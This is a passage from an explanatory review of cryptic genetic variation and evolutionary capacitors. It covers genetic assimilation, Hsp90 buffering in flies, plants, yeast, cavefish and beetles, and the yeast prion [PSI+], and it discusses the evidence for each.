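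The variation was also not entirely cryptic, since some flies had extra veins under normal conditions and selection worked without heat. In the mixed population, though, selection with heat and selection without it each favoured some alleles that the other did not.

New mutations can nevertheless contribute to assimilation. Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, describes a 2017 repeat of Waddington's work in which Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations could drive the process. With 2,500 flies per generation and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per gene copy, such an experiment would produce about four new mutations each generation across 80 genes that affect the crossveins. Most would soon disappear or stay hidden as single recessive copies, but selection could make an occasional one common.

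The evidence favours existing alleles over new mutations as the source of missing crossveins. K. G. Bateman repeated the selection in 1959 with a strain that had no genetic variation and got no response. Marzec and colleagues found many small genetic changes spread across the genome in their lines, and no sign that a new mutation of large effect had swept through any of them.

### A colour switch in the tobacco hornworm

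Selection can also make a revealed trait more dependent on the environment. Caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm, *Manduca sexta*, are normally green, but a mutant strain with less juvenile hormone is black. Yuichiro Suzuki and Frederik Nijhout (2006) found that heat shock turned some of these black caterpillars partly green. They then selected one line for a larger colour change and another for a smaller one.

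After thirteen generations, the first line had evolved a temperature-dependent switch, and its caterpillars were mostly black when reared in cool conditions and green in warm ones. The second line had lost its response to heat, so its caterpillars stayed black at either temperature. Both outcomes came from variation that appeared only when a mutation and a heat shock acted together. Suzuki and Nijhout called the process *genetic accommodation*, a broader term than assimilation because it also covers increases in plasticity.

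### Exposure by mutation and crossing

Genetic changes can reveal hidden variation without any stress. Wild strains of *C. elegans* all build the same egg-laying organ, the vulva, although they differ in the signalling that forms it. Josselin Milloz and colleagues (2008) crossed mutations that disturb vulval development into several wild strains, and in other worms destroyed the cell that produces the signal for the vulva to form. The strains' cells then responded differently, which the differences in signalling could explain. Some of the differences along the pathway compensated for one another, leaving the finished organ unchanged.

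Over long periods, such hidden differences can lead species to build the same organ in different ways. Paaby and Gibson note that *C. elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, worms whose lineages separated about 250 million years ago, rely on different signalling pathways to form the vulva.

Plant breeders can expose hidden differences by crossing species or subspecies. Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass with a very different plant and ear structure. Nick Lauter and John Doebley (2002) studied traits that differ between teosinte and maize but do not vary visibly within teosinte. They crossed two teosinte plants with each other, then crossed the offspring with an inbred line of maize. Each plant in the next generation inherited the same set of maize genes and a different mixture of genes from the two teosintes, so any hereditary differences in these traits had to come from the teosintes.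 Lauter and Doebley mapped several loci responsible for such differences.

The parents in a cross like this differ at so many loci that the effects of particular combinations are hard to isolate. Zebell and colleagues avoided this problem in the tomato study *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* by editing four genes in a uniform genetic background. The genes form two pairs that limit branching in the *inflorescence*, the flower-bearing part of the plant. One pair, *PLT3* and *PLT7*, helps activate the other, *J2* and *EJ2*.

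Two wild relatives of tomato have small deletions in the DNA that regulates *EJ2*. In cultivated plants with a working *J2*, these deletions rarely cause branching, but when *J2* was broken, one of them led to an average of five branches per inflorescence. Zebell and colleagues used gene editing to make similar *EJ2* variants, then crossed plants to obtain 216 combinations of alleles across the four genes. Over four field seasons, they counted the branches on 35,606 inflorescences.

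If mutations acted independently, their effects might multiply. For example, a mutation that doubled branching and one that tripled it would together increase it sixfold. Combining mutations in both genes of a pair usually produced three to nine times as much branching as multiplying their effects would give, and 17 times as much with one *EJ2* variant. This pattern is expected if each gene partly compensates for the loss of its partner.

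Mutations in different pairs had *less* effect together than the rule predicts. A combination of *PLT* mutations increased branching 81-fold in plants with normal *J2* and *EJ2*, but only 2.5-fold in plants where both were already impaired. Zebell and colleagues describe this pattern as *hierarchical epistasis*. Interactions within each pair first determine that pair's effect, and the effects of the two pairs then combine. If A and B are the logarithms of those two effects, the model is

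log(branching relative to normal) = A + B − kAB

where k is a constant. If k is zero, the effects simply multiply. Otherwise the *PLT* mutations contribute A(1 − kB), so damage to *J2* and *EJ2* shrinks every *PLT* effect by the same proportion on the logarithmic scale. The fall from 81-fold to 2.5-fold makes 1 − kB about 0.21. A *PLT3* mutation that multiplies branching by 11 in a normal plant should then multiply it by only about 1.7 in the impaired one. With just one constant for the interactions between pairs, the model fitted the data almost as well as one with 42 separate terms.

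A mutation in this network can therefore be hidden because its partner gene still works, or because other mutations have already caused most of the possible branching. The experiment doesn't show how often wild populations contain such combinations, since most of the alleles it used were artificial.

### How predictable the revealed phenotypes are

An allele's effect can look erratic because it depends on alleles elsewhere in the genome. Waddington crossed his assimilated lines with several stocks and reared the offspring at 18 °C. About 6 percent of the offspring were crossveinless when the other parent came from the original Edinburgh strain, compared with between a quarter and four-fifths when it came from lines of normal flies that he had derived from the upward line. The trait looked nearly recessive in one background and nearly dominant in another. Repeating the same cross should give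 roughly the same proportions, so these differences are not random.

Development also limits the forms that can appear, which biologists call *developmental bias*. Heat shocks in fly pupae repeatedly produce missing crossveins or extra veins, and exposing early embryos to ether produces wing-like halteres. *Organ transformation by environmental disruption of protein integrity and epigenetic memory* (2024) reports that some environmentally induced abnormalities resemble those caused by mutations in major developmental genes. Different genetic changes can also produce similar results. Sabarís and colleagues disabled several genes one at a time and often saw extra veins in much the same positions as in their selected flies. This bias makes a new phenotype easier to predict, but the phenotype may not be useful.

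Genetically identical individuals in the same surroundings can differ by chance, and a threshold turns small differences into large ones. Suppose that random events in development shift the activating factor in the crossveinless model along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A genotype that averages one unit below the threshold will produce the trait in 16 percent of individuals, one that averages exactly at the threshold in 50 percent, and one that averages a unit above it in 84 percent. Selection can move a population from the first genotype to the third, as *Asymmetrical Damage Partitioning in Bacteria* (2016) proposes for traits that arise largely by chance at first and later come under genetic control.

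The tomato plants varied in branching even when their known genes were the same. If branches formed independently at a constant rate, their number would follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the mean. Zebell and colleagues found more variation than this both among plants of the same genotype and among inflorescences on the same plant. Genetic differences cannot easily explain the variation within a plant, but it may not all be random, because small differences in light, nutrition or the timing of growth could contribute.

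Greater variation after a disturbance can come from hidden alleles or from weaker control of developmental accidents. Paaby and Gibson describe mice with the *Tabby* mutation, which have between 12 and 20 whiskers of a particular type on each side of the snout, whereas normal mice almost always have 18 or 19. The wider range alone does not show which is the cause. Breeding from mice with unusually many or few whiskers can help, because the average will shift over generations only if some of the differences are hereditary.

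## Disabling one gene: Hsp90 and other proposed capacitors

The protein Hsp90 is the best-known candidate for a capacitor. Reducing its activity can change almost any part of a fly, and inhibiting it also exposes hidden genetic differences in yeast, plants and fish. Biologists disagree about whether these results show that Hsp90 protects organisms against mutations, or whether many other genes would look like protectors in the same kind of experiment.

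### How a chaperone could hide variants

A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and Hsp90 is a *chaperone*, a protein that helps others fold. Many of the proteins that depend on it, called its clients, relay signals or switch genes on and off during development. According to *Generators of Phenotypic Diversity in the Evolution of Pathogenic Microorganisms*, Hsp90 recognises structural features rather than particular sequences, so it can also bind a client that a mutation has made less stable. If Hsp90 keeps the altered client working, the mutation has no visible effect.

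Heat damages many other proteins, and Hsp90 binds to these too, leaving less for its usual clients. In a hypothetical cell with 100 units of Hsp90, the usual clients need 70. A heat shock damages proteins that need another 50, so the total rises to 120 and each protein gets about 83 percent of the Hsp90 it normally would. A normal client that can function with 70 percent still works, but a mutant version that requires 90 percent fails. Two animals that looked alike before the heat shock may now differ. Cells usually respond to heat by making more chaperones, so a shortage is likely only if the damage outpaces that response.

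Hsp90 can also hide variants that don't change any protein. If one of its clients switches a gene on, a full supply of that client may keep the gene active enough even when the gene's control sequence is weak. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) cite a yeast study in which most of the Hsp90-dependent cryptic variants were in regulatory DNA. Misfolded proteins may therefore explain only a minority of the variation that Hsp90 hides, at least in yeast.

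### Flies, plants, yeast and cavefish

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with a mutant copy of *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90, occasionally developed deformed eyes, wings, legs or other parts. Drugs that inhibit Hsp90 had a similar effect. The type of deformity depended on the fly's genetic background, and both wild populations and laboratory strains carried the hidden variation. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from affected flies, the deformities became more common and soon appeared even in flies with normal *Hsp83*. The same had happened with Waddington's missing crossveins, and the threshold model explains both results.

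A later study, *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (2006), estimated how much the exposed variation could contribute to evolution. It compared seven traits in flies from nine inbred backgrounds, with and without an *Hsp83* mutation, and calculated how a population made up of all nine would respond to selection. The predicted response was higher with the mutation for six of the seven traits. For two bristle counts that hardly vary in normal flies, it was up to 14 times as high under some forms of selection. But the mutation also increased random variation, which does not contribute to the response to selection.

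Critics objected that such large deformities would always be harmful. In *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006) tested this with six lines of flies, all descended from one male with deformed eyes and three or four normal females. They had selected three lines for the deformity and three against it, until its frequency differed up to 120-fold between lines. They found no differences in viability, lifespan or competitive success. The deformity therefore need not be harmful in the laboratory, although nobody has found an environment in which it helps.

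*Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation* reports a survey of more than 4,500 flies from 42 populations around the world. A few had mobile DNA inserted in or near *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90. These flies had fewer offspring, died sooner and competed poorly. In nature, a temporary shortage of Hsp90 is therefore a more plausible way to expose hidden variation than a mutation in that gene. The researchers also inbred flies from three of the populations for three or four generations and concluded that normal *Hsp83* can reduce the harm that inbreeding does to fertility.

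Christine Queitsch and colleagues (2002) found a similar pattern in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Inhibiting Hsp90 produced different abnormalities in different inbred lines, and most were milder than the deformities in flies. Sangster, Salathia and colleagues (2008), in *HSP90-buffered genetic variation is common in Arabidopsis thaliana*, concluded that such hidden genetic variation is widespread in the species. However, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, point out that the abnormalities typical of each line also appeared without the inhibitor, though less often and in milder form. Hsp90 was therefore partly suppressing variation among genetically similar plants.

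Daniel Jarosz and Susan Lindquist (2010) studied the offspring of a cross between two yeast strains. Hsp90 buffered some variants, hiding their effects, but about as many had an effect only while Hsp90 was working. A gene *potentiates* a variant if the variant has a larger effect when the gene is active. A gene that potentiates as many variants as it buffers does not make the organism more robust overall.

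The cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus* may link Hsp90 to evolution in the wild. It has surface populations with eyes and cave populations that have lost them. Nicolas Rohner and colleagues (2013) inhibited Hsp90 in surface fish and exposed heritable differences in eye size. *Tenth International Symposium on the Hsp90 chaperone machine*, a report of a 2022 meeting, notes that cave water, which has few dissolved salts, triggers the same cellular response as heat. Fish that entered the caves could therefore have shown more variation in eye size just when smaller eyes became an advantage. The experiment did not identify the genes responsible, and it cannot show that the ancestors of today's cavefish lost their eyes in this way.

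### Could losing Hsp90 create new mutations?

Severe loss of Hsp90 can activate transposable elements, so some of the variation that appeared in these experiments could have been new.

New mutations played a part in the 2017 heat-shock experiments described in Genes to Genomes. Four fly phenotypes with well-known genetic causes, including sepia eyes and forked bristles, appeared between the fourth and twelfth generations of treatment, and sequencing identified the mutations responsible.

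The timing and repeatability of a trait help distinguish the two explanations. If the alleles were already present, the same abnormalities should appear soon after Hsp90 activity falls, and again when someone repeats the experiment with the same stock. New insertions should differ between repeats. The fly deformities depended strongly on genetic background, which fits existing alleles better. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* accepts that severe impairment of Hsp90 causes some mutations but concludes that they cannot explain all the variation.

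The dose matters too. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues gave yeast a low dose of the Hsp90 inhibitor geldanamycin, which hardly slowed growth, and usually averaged the shapes of 500 to 1,000 cells from each strain. A new insertion in one or two of those cells would barely change the average, so their results cannot depend on new mutations. New mutations could affect the results of an experiment that heavily impairs Hsp90 over several generations of flies.

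### Reduced eyes in the flour beetle

Sayed and colleagues searched a genetically varied stock of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, for a trait that Hsp90 hides, the gene responsible for it and an environment in which it is useful. To lower the activity of the gene *Hsp83*, they injected male pupae with matching double-stranded RNA, then mated the adults with untreated females. Many offspring had malformed legs, but the malformations were not inherited. Among the grandchildren, 32 of 757 beetles had unusually small eyes, a trait never seen in this stock before, and it persisted in later generations without further treatment. The affected adults' eyes were less than half the normal size and had about 75 percent fewer of the small units that make up a compound eye.

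Feeding larvae a drug that inhibits Hsp90 produced reduced eyes in 39 of 764 offspring, and two repeats produced them in up to 1 percent of grandchildren. When Sayed and colleagues crossed a reduced-eye line from the RNA experiment with one from the drug experiment, all the offspring had reduced eyes. Both lines therefore carried recessive alleles at the same locus. Transposable elements are unlikely to have inserted into the same gene in separate experiments, so the allele was probably already in the stock.

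Sayed and colleagues waited until the 51st generation to look for the allele, by which time recombination had broken up the chromosomes around it. They compared DNA from pools of 50 reduced-eye and 50 normal-eye beetles in each of two lines. Both comparisons pointed to the same short region, which contains *atonal*, a gene insects need to develop light-sensitive cells. Lowering its activity in larvae with normal eyes produced reduced eyes in 41 to 74 percent of adults. None of the differences within *atonal* altered its protein, so the responsible variant is probably in nearby regulatory DNA, though they have not identified it. Cutting *Hsp83* activity by half also lowered *atonal* activity by about 70 percent.

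Reduced eyes were an advantage in constant light, where pairs with reduced eyes produced an average of 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for their normal-eyed siblings. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, which is not a significant difference. Comparing siblings controls for most of the genetic background, but alleles close to *atonal* tend to be inherited with it and may have contributed to the advantage.

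It is less clear that Hsp90 had been hiding the allele. In the RNA experiment, reduced eyes appeared in only two of 15 families of grandchildren, at frequencies of 25.5 and 29.4 percent. When both parents carry one copy of a recessive allele, about 25 percent of their offspring should show the trait, even if Hsp90 has no influence on the allele. Breeding from a few founders can bring such copies together. Sayed and colleagues compared their treated beetles with controls, but a rare allele can be missing from a small set of control families by chance.

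The trait also remained visible after Hsp90 had recovered, which is puzzling. In one line bred only from reduced-eye beetles, 99.6 percent of beetles still had reduced eyes in the generations where any exceptions appeared. Sayed and colleagues found normal *Hsp83* activity in such lines. If working Hsp90 had hidden the allele in the original stock, it should have hidden it here too. They suspect that losing Hsp90 also caused an epigenetic change that lasted for generations. When they fed beetles from these lines drugs that affect the proteins DNA is wound around, up to a third of the offspring had normal eyes. This supports their explanation by showing that chromatin, the combination of DNA and those proteins, can influence the trait, but it doesn't show that losing Hsp90 altered the chromatin in the first place.

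Beetles may sometimes lower their own Hsp90 levels. In *Downregulation of the evolutionary capacitor Hsp90 is mediated by social cues*, Peuß, Eggert and colleagues (2015) found that healthy beetles reduced the activity of two Hsp90 genes when kept with wounded ones. This reduction could expose hidden genetic variation when the surroundings are dangerous, but the experiment did not test whether it is large enough to do so.

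### How selection can make a gene look like a buffer

Even if an allele was present before the experiment, its appearance does not show that Hsp90 protects against mutations in general. As *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* points out, natural populations are a biased sample for Hsp90, just as they were for gene G in the earlier example. The bias also affects measurements of variance. Suppose that four genotypes have these trait values:

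| Genotype | Hsp90 working | Hsp90 inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 13 |

If the genotypes are equally common, the variance is 4.5 in both columns. Inhibiting Hsp90 changes every genotype's trait value but does not make the group more variable. If stabilizing selection around 10 removes A and B while Hsp90 is working, only C and D remain. Their variance is 0 with working Hsp90 and 9 without it, so Hsp90 now looks like a perfect buffer, even though only the sample of genotypes has changed. This example applies Hermisson and Wagner's general argument about hidden variation to a single gene.

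Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues picture the two patterns on a graph, with a line joining each genotype's two values. With all four genotypes, the lines cross because Hsp90 changes how the genotypes rank. With only C and D, the lines spread apart. Lines that spread when the gene stops working indicate buffering, and lines that draw together indicate potentiation.

### From noisy cells to new mutations

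Many genes besides Hsp90 make a trait more variable when they are lost. Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, analysed 4,718 strains of baker's yeast, each missing a different gene, using 220 measurements of shape and internal structure from about 200 cells per strain. The cells within a strain were genetically almost identical and grew together, so most differences between them came from chance or from small differences in their surroundings.

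The spread of a measurement often depends on its average, so Levy and Siegal looked for strains whose cells varied more than their averages predicted. They identified 502 candidate genes and estimated that about a third were false positives, which leaves more than 300. They then remeasured 50 of the strongest candidates alongside 50 control strains, and the candidates were still more variable overall. *RAD27* was one clear exception. Losing this gene raises the mutation rate, so the extra variation in the original strain may have come from new mutations.

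Many of the candidate genes are *hubs*, genes whose proteins interact with many others. They have more connections than other nonessential yeast genes, though fewer than essential ones. This agrees with Siegal's earlier simulations with Bergman, in which most of the genes in a network exposed variation when disabled. But the yeast screen measured resistance to noise, and a gene that makes cells more uniform may not reduce the effects of mutations.

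To test a gene's effect on new mutations, biologists can use *mutation-accumulation lines*. They divide a uniform stock into many lines and repeatedly restart each one from a single randomly chosen individual. Harmful mutations then persist almost as easily as neutral ones, unless they are lethal or nearly so. If a gene buffers mutations, disabling it should make the lines differ more from one another.

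Richardson and colleagues ran this test on *HTZ1*, one of the strongest candidates from the screen. It encodes a variant of one of the proteins that package DNA, and yeast needs it to activate many genes fully. Their lines came from 151 copies of one ancestor. An earlier experiment had grown each copy for about 2,060 generations, restarting it from a single cell about every 20 generations. If the number of cells doubles each generation, the effective population size is only about 10, so selection does little to remove mutations that slow growth by a few percent. Each line should have gained about eight single-letter changes per copy of the genome.

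The researchers deleted *HTZ1* in 79 of the lines and compared each with an otherwise identical line that still had the gene. They combined 187 measurements of cell shape into 33 independent measures. Without *HTZ1*, cells within a line varied more on all 33 measures, and the increase was clear for 30. But differences between lines were clearly larger without *HTZ1* for only four measures, clearly smaller for five and not clearly different for the other 24. The deletion affected different lines in different ways, so *HTZ1* interacts with new mutations, but it does not reduce their overall effect.

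Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues then used a similar design for Hsp90, but with the inhibitor geldanamycin instead of a deletion. In mutation-accumulation lines, inhibiting Hsp90 clearly reduced the differences between lines for seven of 29 measures of cell shape and did not clearly increase them for any. Functional Hsp90 therefore tended to make the effects of new mutations larger. It mainly changed how the lines ranked relative to one another, with little effect on the overall variance.

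Natural yeasts gave the opposite result. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested 36 strains from ale brewing, 24 from varied habitats and two sets of 18 from a wild relative of baker's yeast. In all four collections, inhibiting Hsp90 tended to make the strains more different. These strains had much more genetic variation than the mutation-accumulation lines but were not much more varied in shape. This is what one would expect if stabilizing selection had removed the alleles with visible effects.

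The ancestor of the mutation-accumulation lines might have reacted unusually to the inhibitor, so Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also tested 78 offspring from a cross between two very different strains. The alleles in these offspring had already passed through selection, but most of the combinations were new. Inhibition clearly reduced the differences between the offspring for six measures and increased them for none. Selection therefore seems to affect which alleles occur together as well as which survive.

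A second inhibitor with a different chemical structure produced almost the same changes as geldanamycin, with a typical correlation of 0.95. Shortening the growth period produced less similar changes, with a correlation of 0.76. The results are therefore probably due to the loss of Hsp90 activity rather than slower growth.

These experiments are strong evidence that Hsp90 does not generally buffer new mutations that affect yeast cell shape. Hsp90 could still buffer new mutations that affect other traits or occur in other organisms, since animal development depends on many signalling proteins that yeast lacks. Nobody has done a comparable test on the fly deformities that made Hsp90 famous.

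### Potentiation and the chaperone Gim3

Potentiation matters most when the mutation is useful. The antifungal drug fluconazole blocks an enzyme that yeast needs to make its cell membrane, which causes a toxic substance to build up. Mutations in the gene *ERG3* prevent the build-up, so the cells can grow. According to *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*, Leah Cowen and Susan Lindquist found that strains with these mutations lost their resistance when Hsp90 levels fell. Strains that evolved under slowly rising doses resisted the drug by pumping it out of the cell, and Hsp90 had no such effect on them. Potentiation can therefore differ between mutations that produce the same trait, depending on how they work.

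The 2026 Gim3 study tested whether other chaperones do the same. Gim3 is part of a complex that helps fold the proteins of the cell's internal skeleton. In an earlier screen of about 4,500 yeast genes, it was among the strongest buffers against new mutations. Most of the other buffering genes found in that screen encode chaperones or proteins that modify chromatin. If those results hold up, Richardson and colleagues' negative finding for *HTZ1* does not extend to every candidate.

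The researchers removed *GIM3* from the yeast genome and put it back on a small ring of DNA that they could later make the cells lose. They used a chemical mutagen to cause roughly 100 mutations per genome, then grew part of the culture with the gene and part without it. On plates with a high dose of fluconazole, cells with *GIM3* formed about four times as many colonies as cells without it. Without the mutagen, no colonies grew, and *GIM3* made no difference to the cells' sensitivity to the drug. The gene therefore helped particular mutations produce resistance.

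In a further test, more than 80 percent of the resistant mutants grew less well on fluconazole after losing *GIM3*. This percentage probably overstates how often resistance mutations depend on the gene. The researchers had collected the mutants from cultures that contained *GIM3*, so they would have missed any mutation that gave resistance only without it. The comparison of colony numbers avoids this problem because it included survivors both with and without the gene.

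Gim3 may therefore hide one set of mutations and strengthen the effects of another. On plates without the drug, mutated cells formed smaller colonies if they lacked *GIM3*. The study counts this as potentiation too, but buffering could also explain it, because harmful mutations would slow growth more without the chaperone. Measuring growth in one environment cannot show whether the gene makes yeast more robust in general.

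### What the word capacitor can still claim

A mutation can reveal hidden variation in one genetic background and have no visible effect in another. In *Transcriptional Derepression Uncovers Cryptic Higher-Order Genetic Interactions*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2015) crossed two yeast strains that both form smooth colonies. A mutation in the gene *IRA2* made some of the offspring form rough colonies, but the parent strains stayed smooth even with the mutation. Most of the rough offspring had inherited particular alleles of four other genes, two from each parent. If the four genes are inherited independently, only one offspring in 16 has all four alleles. Deleting a different gene, *SFL1*, also produced rough colonies, and 43 of the 44 analysed had the same four alleles.

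*IRA2* and *SFL1*, neither of which is a chaperone, normally help keep other genes switched off, including one that yeast needs to form rough colonies. In this cross, both act as capacitors for largely the same hidden variation, but disabling them would reveal no variation in colony shape in a population without those alleles. Whether a gene acts as a capacitor depends on how it interacts with the variants around it, so a biologist who calls a gene a capacitor should also name the population and the trait.

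In this limited sense, Hsp90 is a capacitor in several species, because reducing its activity exposes heritable differences that were already present. Those differences could help a population adapt whether or not Hsp90 buffers new mutations. The stronger claim, that Hsp90 makes organisms more robust to new mutations, failed its most direct test in yeast. The evidence is even weaker that natural selection favoured a capacitor because it can release variation when conditions change. Levy and Siegal note that most biologists are sceptical of this, although models allow it. The debate has centred on the yeast prion [PSI+].

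## The yeast prion [PSI+] and the dispute over evolvability

In baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the protein Sup35 can become a *prion*, a form of a protein that converts other copies of the protein to its own shape. Biologists write [PSI+] for the prion and for cells that have it, and [psi−] for cells without it. [PSI+] makes cells read past the ends of their genes when making proteins, so stretches of DNA that normally have almost no effect add extra segments to those proteins.

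Some biologists think evolution has preserved the [PSI+] switch because it helps yeast adapt, while others regard [PSI+] as a side effect or a disease. The dispute involves three claims: that [PSI+] reveals hidden variation, that this variation sometimes helps, and that the switch evolved because it helps. The first two could be true even if the third is false.

### How a prion exposes hidden sequences

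A ribosome makes a protein by reading messenger RNA, a copy of the gene, three letters at a time. Each group of three letters, or *codon*, specifies an amino acid, except for the three stop codons (UAA, UAG and UGA). Sup35 helps the ribosome stop at these codons and release the finished protein.

Yeast cannot live without the part of Sup35 that helps end translation. Two other parts, N and M, allow the protein to form a prion. Sup35 molecules in the prion form clump together and capture newly made Sup35. When a cell divides, its daughter receives some of the clumps, so the daughter is also [PSI+] even though its DNA has not changed.

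The clumps leave less working Sup35, so ribosomes more often insert an amino acid at a stop codon and continue translating. In *Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI +]*, Griswold and Masel put the rate of this *readthrough* at 0.3 percent in [psi−] cells and 1 percent in [PSI+] cells. *A yeast prion provides a mechanism for genetic variation and phenotypic diversity* (True and Lindquist, 2000) reports measured rates from 0.2 to 16 percent in [PSI+] cells, depending on the strain and the stop codon.

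In an invented example, two strains differ by one nucleotide just after the stop codon UAA. X stands for whichever amino acid the ribosome inserts at that codon.

| Strain | Messenger RNA | Normal protein | Protein after readthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AUG GCU AAA UGG UAA CCU GAU UGC UAG | Met-Ala-Lys-Trp | Met-Ala-Lys-Trp-X-Pro-Asp-Cys |
| 2 | AUG GCU AAA UGG UAA CUU GAU UGC UAG | Met-Ala-Lys-Trp | Met-Ala-Lys-Trp-X-Leu-Asp-Cys |

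Both strains normally make the same protein. Readthrough adds a tail that contains proline in the first strain and leucine in the second. This can happen at thousands of genes at once. Even [psi−] cells make the longer protein about three times in a thousand, so selection can act weakly on the extra sequence. Masel's argument that stored variation is better than random depends on this slight exposure.

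Mutations can also put a stop codon in the middle of a gene, and readthrough then restores a little of the full-length protein. Fitzpatrick, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Inactivating Stop Codon Mutations in Forty Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains*, found 376 cases of such stops across the forty strains. In strain G600, [PSI+] cells resisted some chemicals that damage the cell wall better than [psi−] cells did. The researchers traced this difference partly to a single stop, since giving [psi−] cells an intact copy of the interrupted gene restored part of the resistance.

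### Better, worse or the same

True and Lindquist compared [PSI+] and [psi−] cells in seven laboratory strains. To make each pair, they treated [PSI+] cells with guanidine hydrochloride, which eliminates the prion but should leave the genes unchanged. They then grew the pairs in more than 150 conditions, with different foods, salts, poisons and temperatures.

The two members of a pair grew about equally well on standard rich medium. In other conditions the prion often affected growth, but its effect depended on the strain. Strain 5V-H19 could grow on the sugar galactose only with the prion, and on a dose of the antibiotic bleomycin only without it. Another strain showed the opposite pattern on bleomycin. Such differences are consistent with [PSI+] revealing variation between strains, because a general effect of faulty translation should be similar in all of them.

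All seven strains grew more slowly with the prion than without it on medium containing a high dose of zinc chloride, which may be a general effect of the prion. *Prion-dependent proteome remodeling in response to environmental stress* later confirmed this sensitivity, although its severity varied with the strain and the form of the prion.

True and Lindquist's main table gives growth scores for 71 conditions in seven strains, or 497 pairs. Treating any difference in score as a difference in growth gives these totals:

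| Growth with [PSI+] compared with [psi−] | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better | about 50 | 10% |
| Worse | about 130 | 26% |
| Same | about 240 | 48% |
| Neither grew | about 75 | 15% |

The prion therefore improved growth in about 28 percent of the pairs in which it made a difference, but in only 10 percent of all pairs. True and Lindquist wrote that it had a substantial effect in nearly half of the conditions and that the effect was positive in "more than 25% of these tests". Wells (2000), in *Prion-driven evolution*, shortened this to more than 25 percent of "the tests", which makes the prion sound much more useful than it was. Tyedmers, Madariaga and Lindquist (2008), in *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress*, say in their summary that the new phenotypes are advantageous roughly 25 percent of the time. They specify in their introduction that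 this applies only to conditions in which [PSI+] produces a new phenotype.

The 497 pairs are not independent tests. Two strains grew worse with the prion on nearly all of the eight nitrogen sources in the table, and those 15 negative results could have a single cause, such as one altered protein that cells need to use nitrogen. Some of the strains also share ancestry. The 28 percent figure therefore describes only this experiment and does not estimate how often [PSI+] would help yeast in nature.

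In 2004 True, Berlin and Lindquist found that all the new traits they tested involved readthrough of stop codons. Traits that at first depended on the prion could also become permanent when sexual reproduction reshuffled the strains' genes. This resembles Waddington's genetic assimilation, with the prion in place of the heat shock.

Readthrough can expose differences between strains even without the prion. *Comprehensive survey of condition-specific reproductive isolation reveals genetic incompatibility in yeast* reports on 23 natural isolates carrying *SUP7*, a gene that makes cells insert an amino acid at some stop codons. The isolates differed more in growth with *SUP7* than without it in 7 of 11 conditions. In nearly half the cases, *SUP7* raised fitness by more than 10 percent. But the researchers measured growth under stress relative to growth on ordinary medium. If *SUP7* slows growth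 on ordinary medium, this measure can rise even when the stressed cells grow no better than they would without *SUP7*.

### Stress makes the switch more frequent

A switch that usually does harm would be more useful if it operated mainly when cells were already struggling. Tyedmers and colleagues tested whether stress makes [PSI+] appear more often. They gave the normal rate as one cell in a million to one in ten million, so they used a strain whose altered Sup35 switches more readily. This strain also had a stop codon in a gene for making adenine, so they could find [PSI+] cells by growing colonies without adenine.

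Brief shocks had no significant effect on switching, but 12 to 24 hours of stress did. Common salt at 1 mole per litre affected neither growth nor switching. At 1.5 moles per litre it halved the number of cells and increased switching fourfold, and at 2 moles per litre it reduced the number of cells tenfold and increased switching about tenfold. The largest increase under any stress was about 60-fold. Cells kept in water or without sugar also stopped multiplying but did not switch more often, so slow growth alone cannot explain the increase.

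[PSI+] cells might instead have become more common because they survived the stress better. Tyedmers and colleagues tested this by exposing mixtures of [PSI+] and [psi−] cells to the same conditions. The prion gave a significant advantage in only two conditions and was neutral or harmful in most. Stress therefore increases switching whether or not [PSI+] helps.

This result fits the idea that cells switch to [PSI+], a risky change, more often when they have less to lose. It also fits the simpler explanation that severe stress makes many proteins misfold, so a protein that clumps easily should clump more often. Tyedmers and colleagues themselves suggest this mechanism, and they accept that the switch may have arisen for reasons other than making yeast more evolvable. Even a 60-fold increase from one in a million would convert only about one cell in 17,000.

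### How selection could favour the switch

Masel (2013) compares [PSI+] to the seeds of annual plants, some of which stay dormant even in good years. Dormancy is a disadvantage in those years, but it protects the lineage if a bad year kills all the seedlings. Occasionally producing [PSI+] cells likewise puts a yeast lineage at a small disadvantage, but some of those cells may do well when conditions change.

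Masel and Aviv Bergman modelled the evolution of this switch in 2003 without sex. Griswold and Masel added sex in 2009 because sex can prevent selection from favouring genes that raise the mutation rate. Recombination soon separates such a gene from the useful mutations it causes, so the gene spreads little when they do.

Their model follows two alleles of a gene that controls whether [PSI+] can appear. Cells with the allele *prf⁺* sometimes form the prion, and cells with *prf⁰* never do. Real yeast also have such *modifiers*. According to *Spontaneous Variants of the [RNQ+] Prion in Yeast*, for example, new [PSI+] prions need another prion, [PIN+], to form. In the model, both kinds of cell can pass on [PSI+] once they have it, so *prf⁰* cells can acquire the prion by mating and benefit from it without the disadvantage of forming it at other times.

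The environment alternates between long periods in which [PSI+] is harmful and periods in which it helps. Griswold and Masel took most of their numbers from measurements of yeast:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a *prf⁺* cell becomes [PSI+], per generation | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that a mutation destroys a given stop codon, per cell division | 1.3 in a billion |
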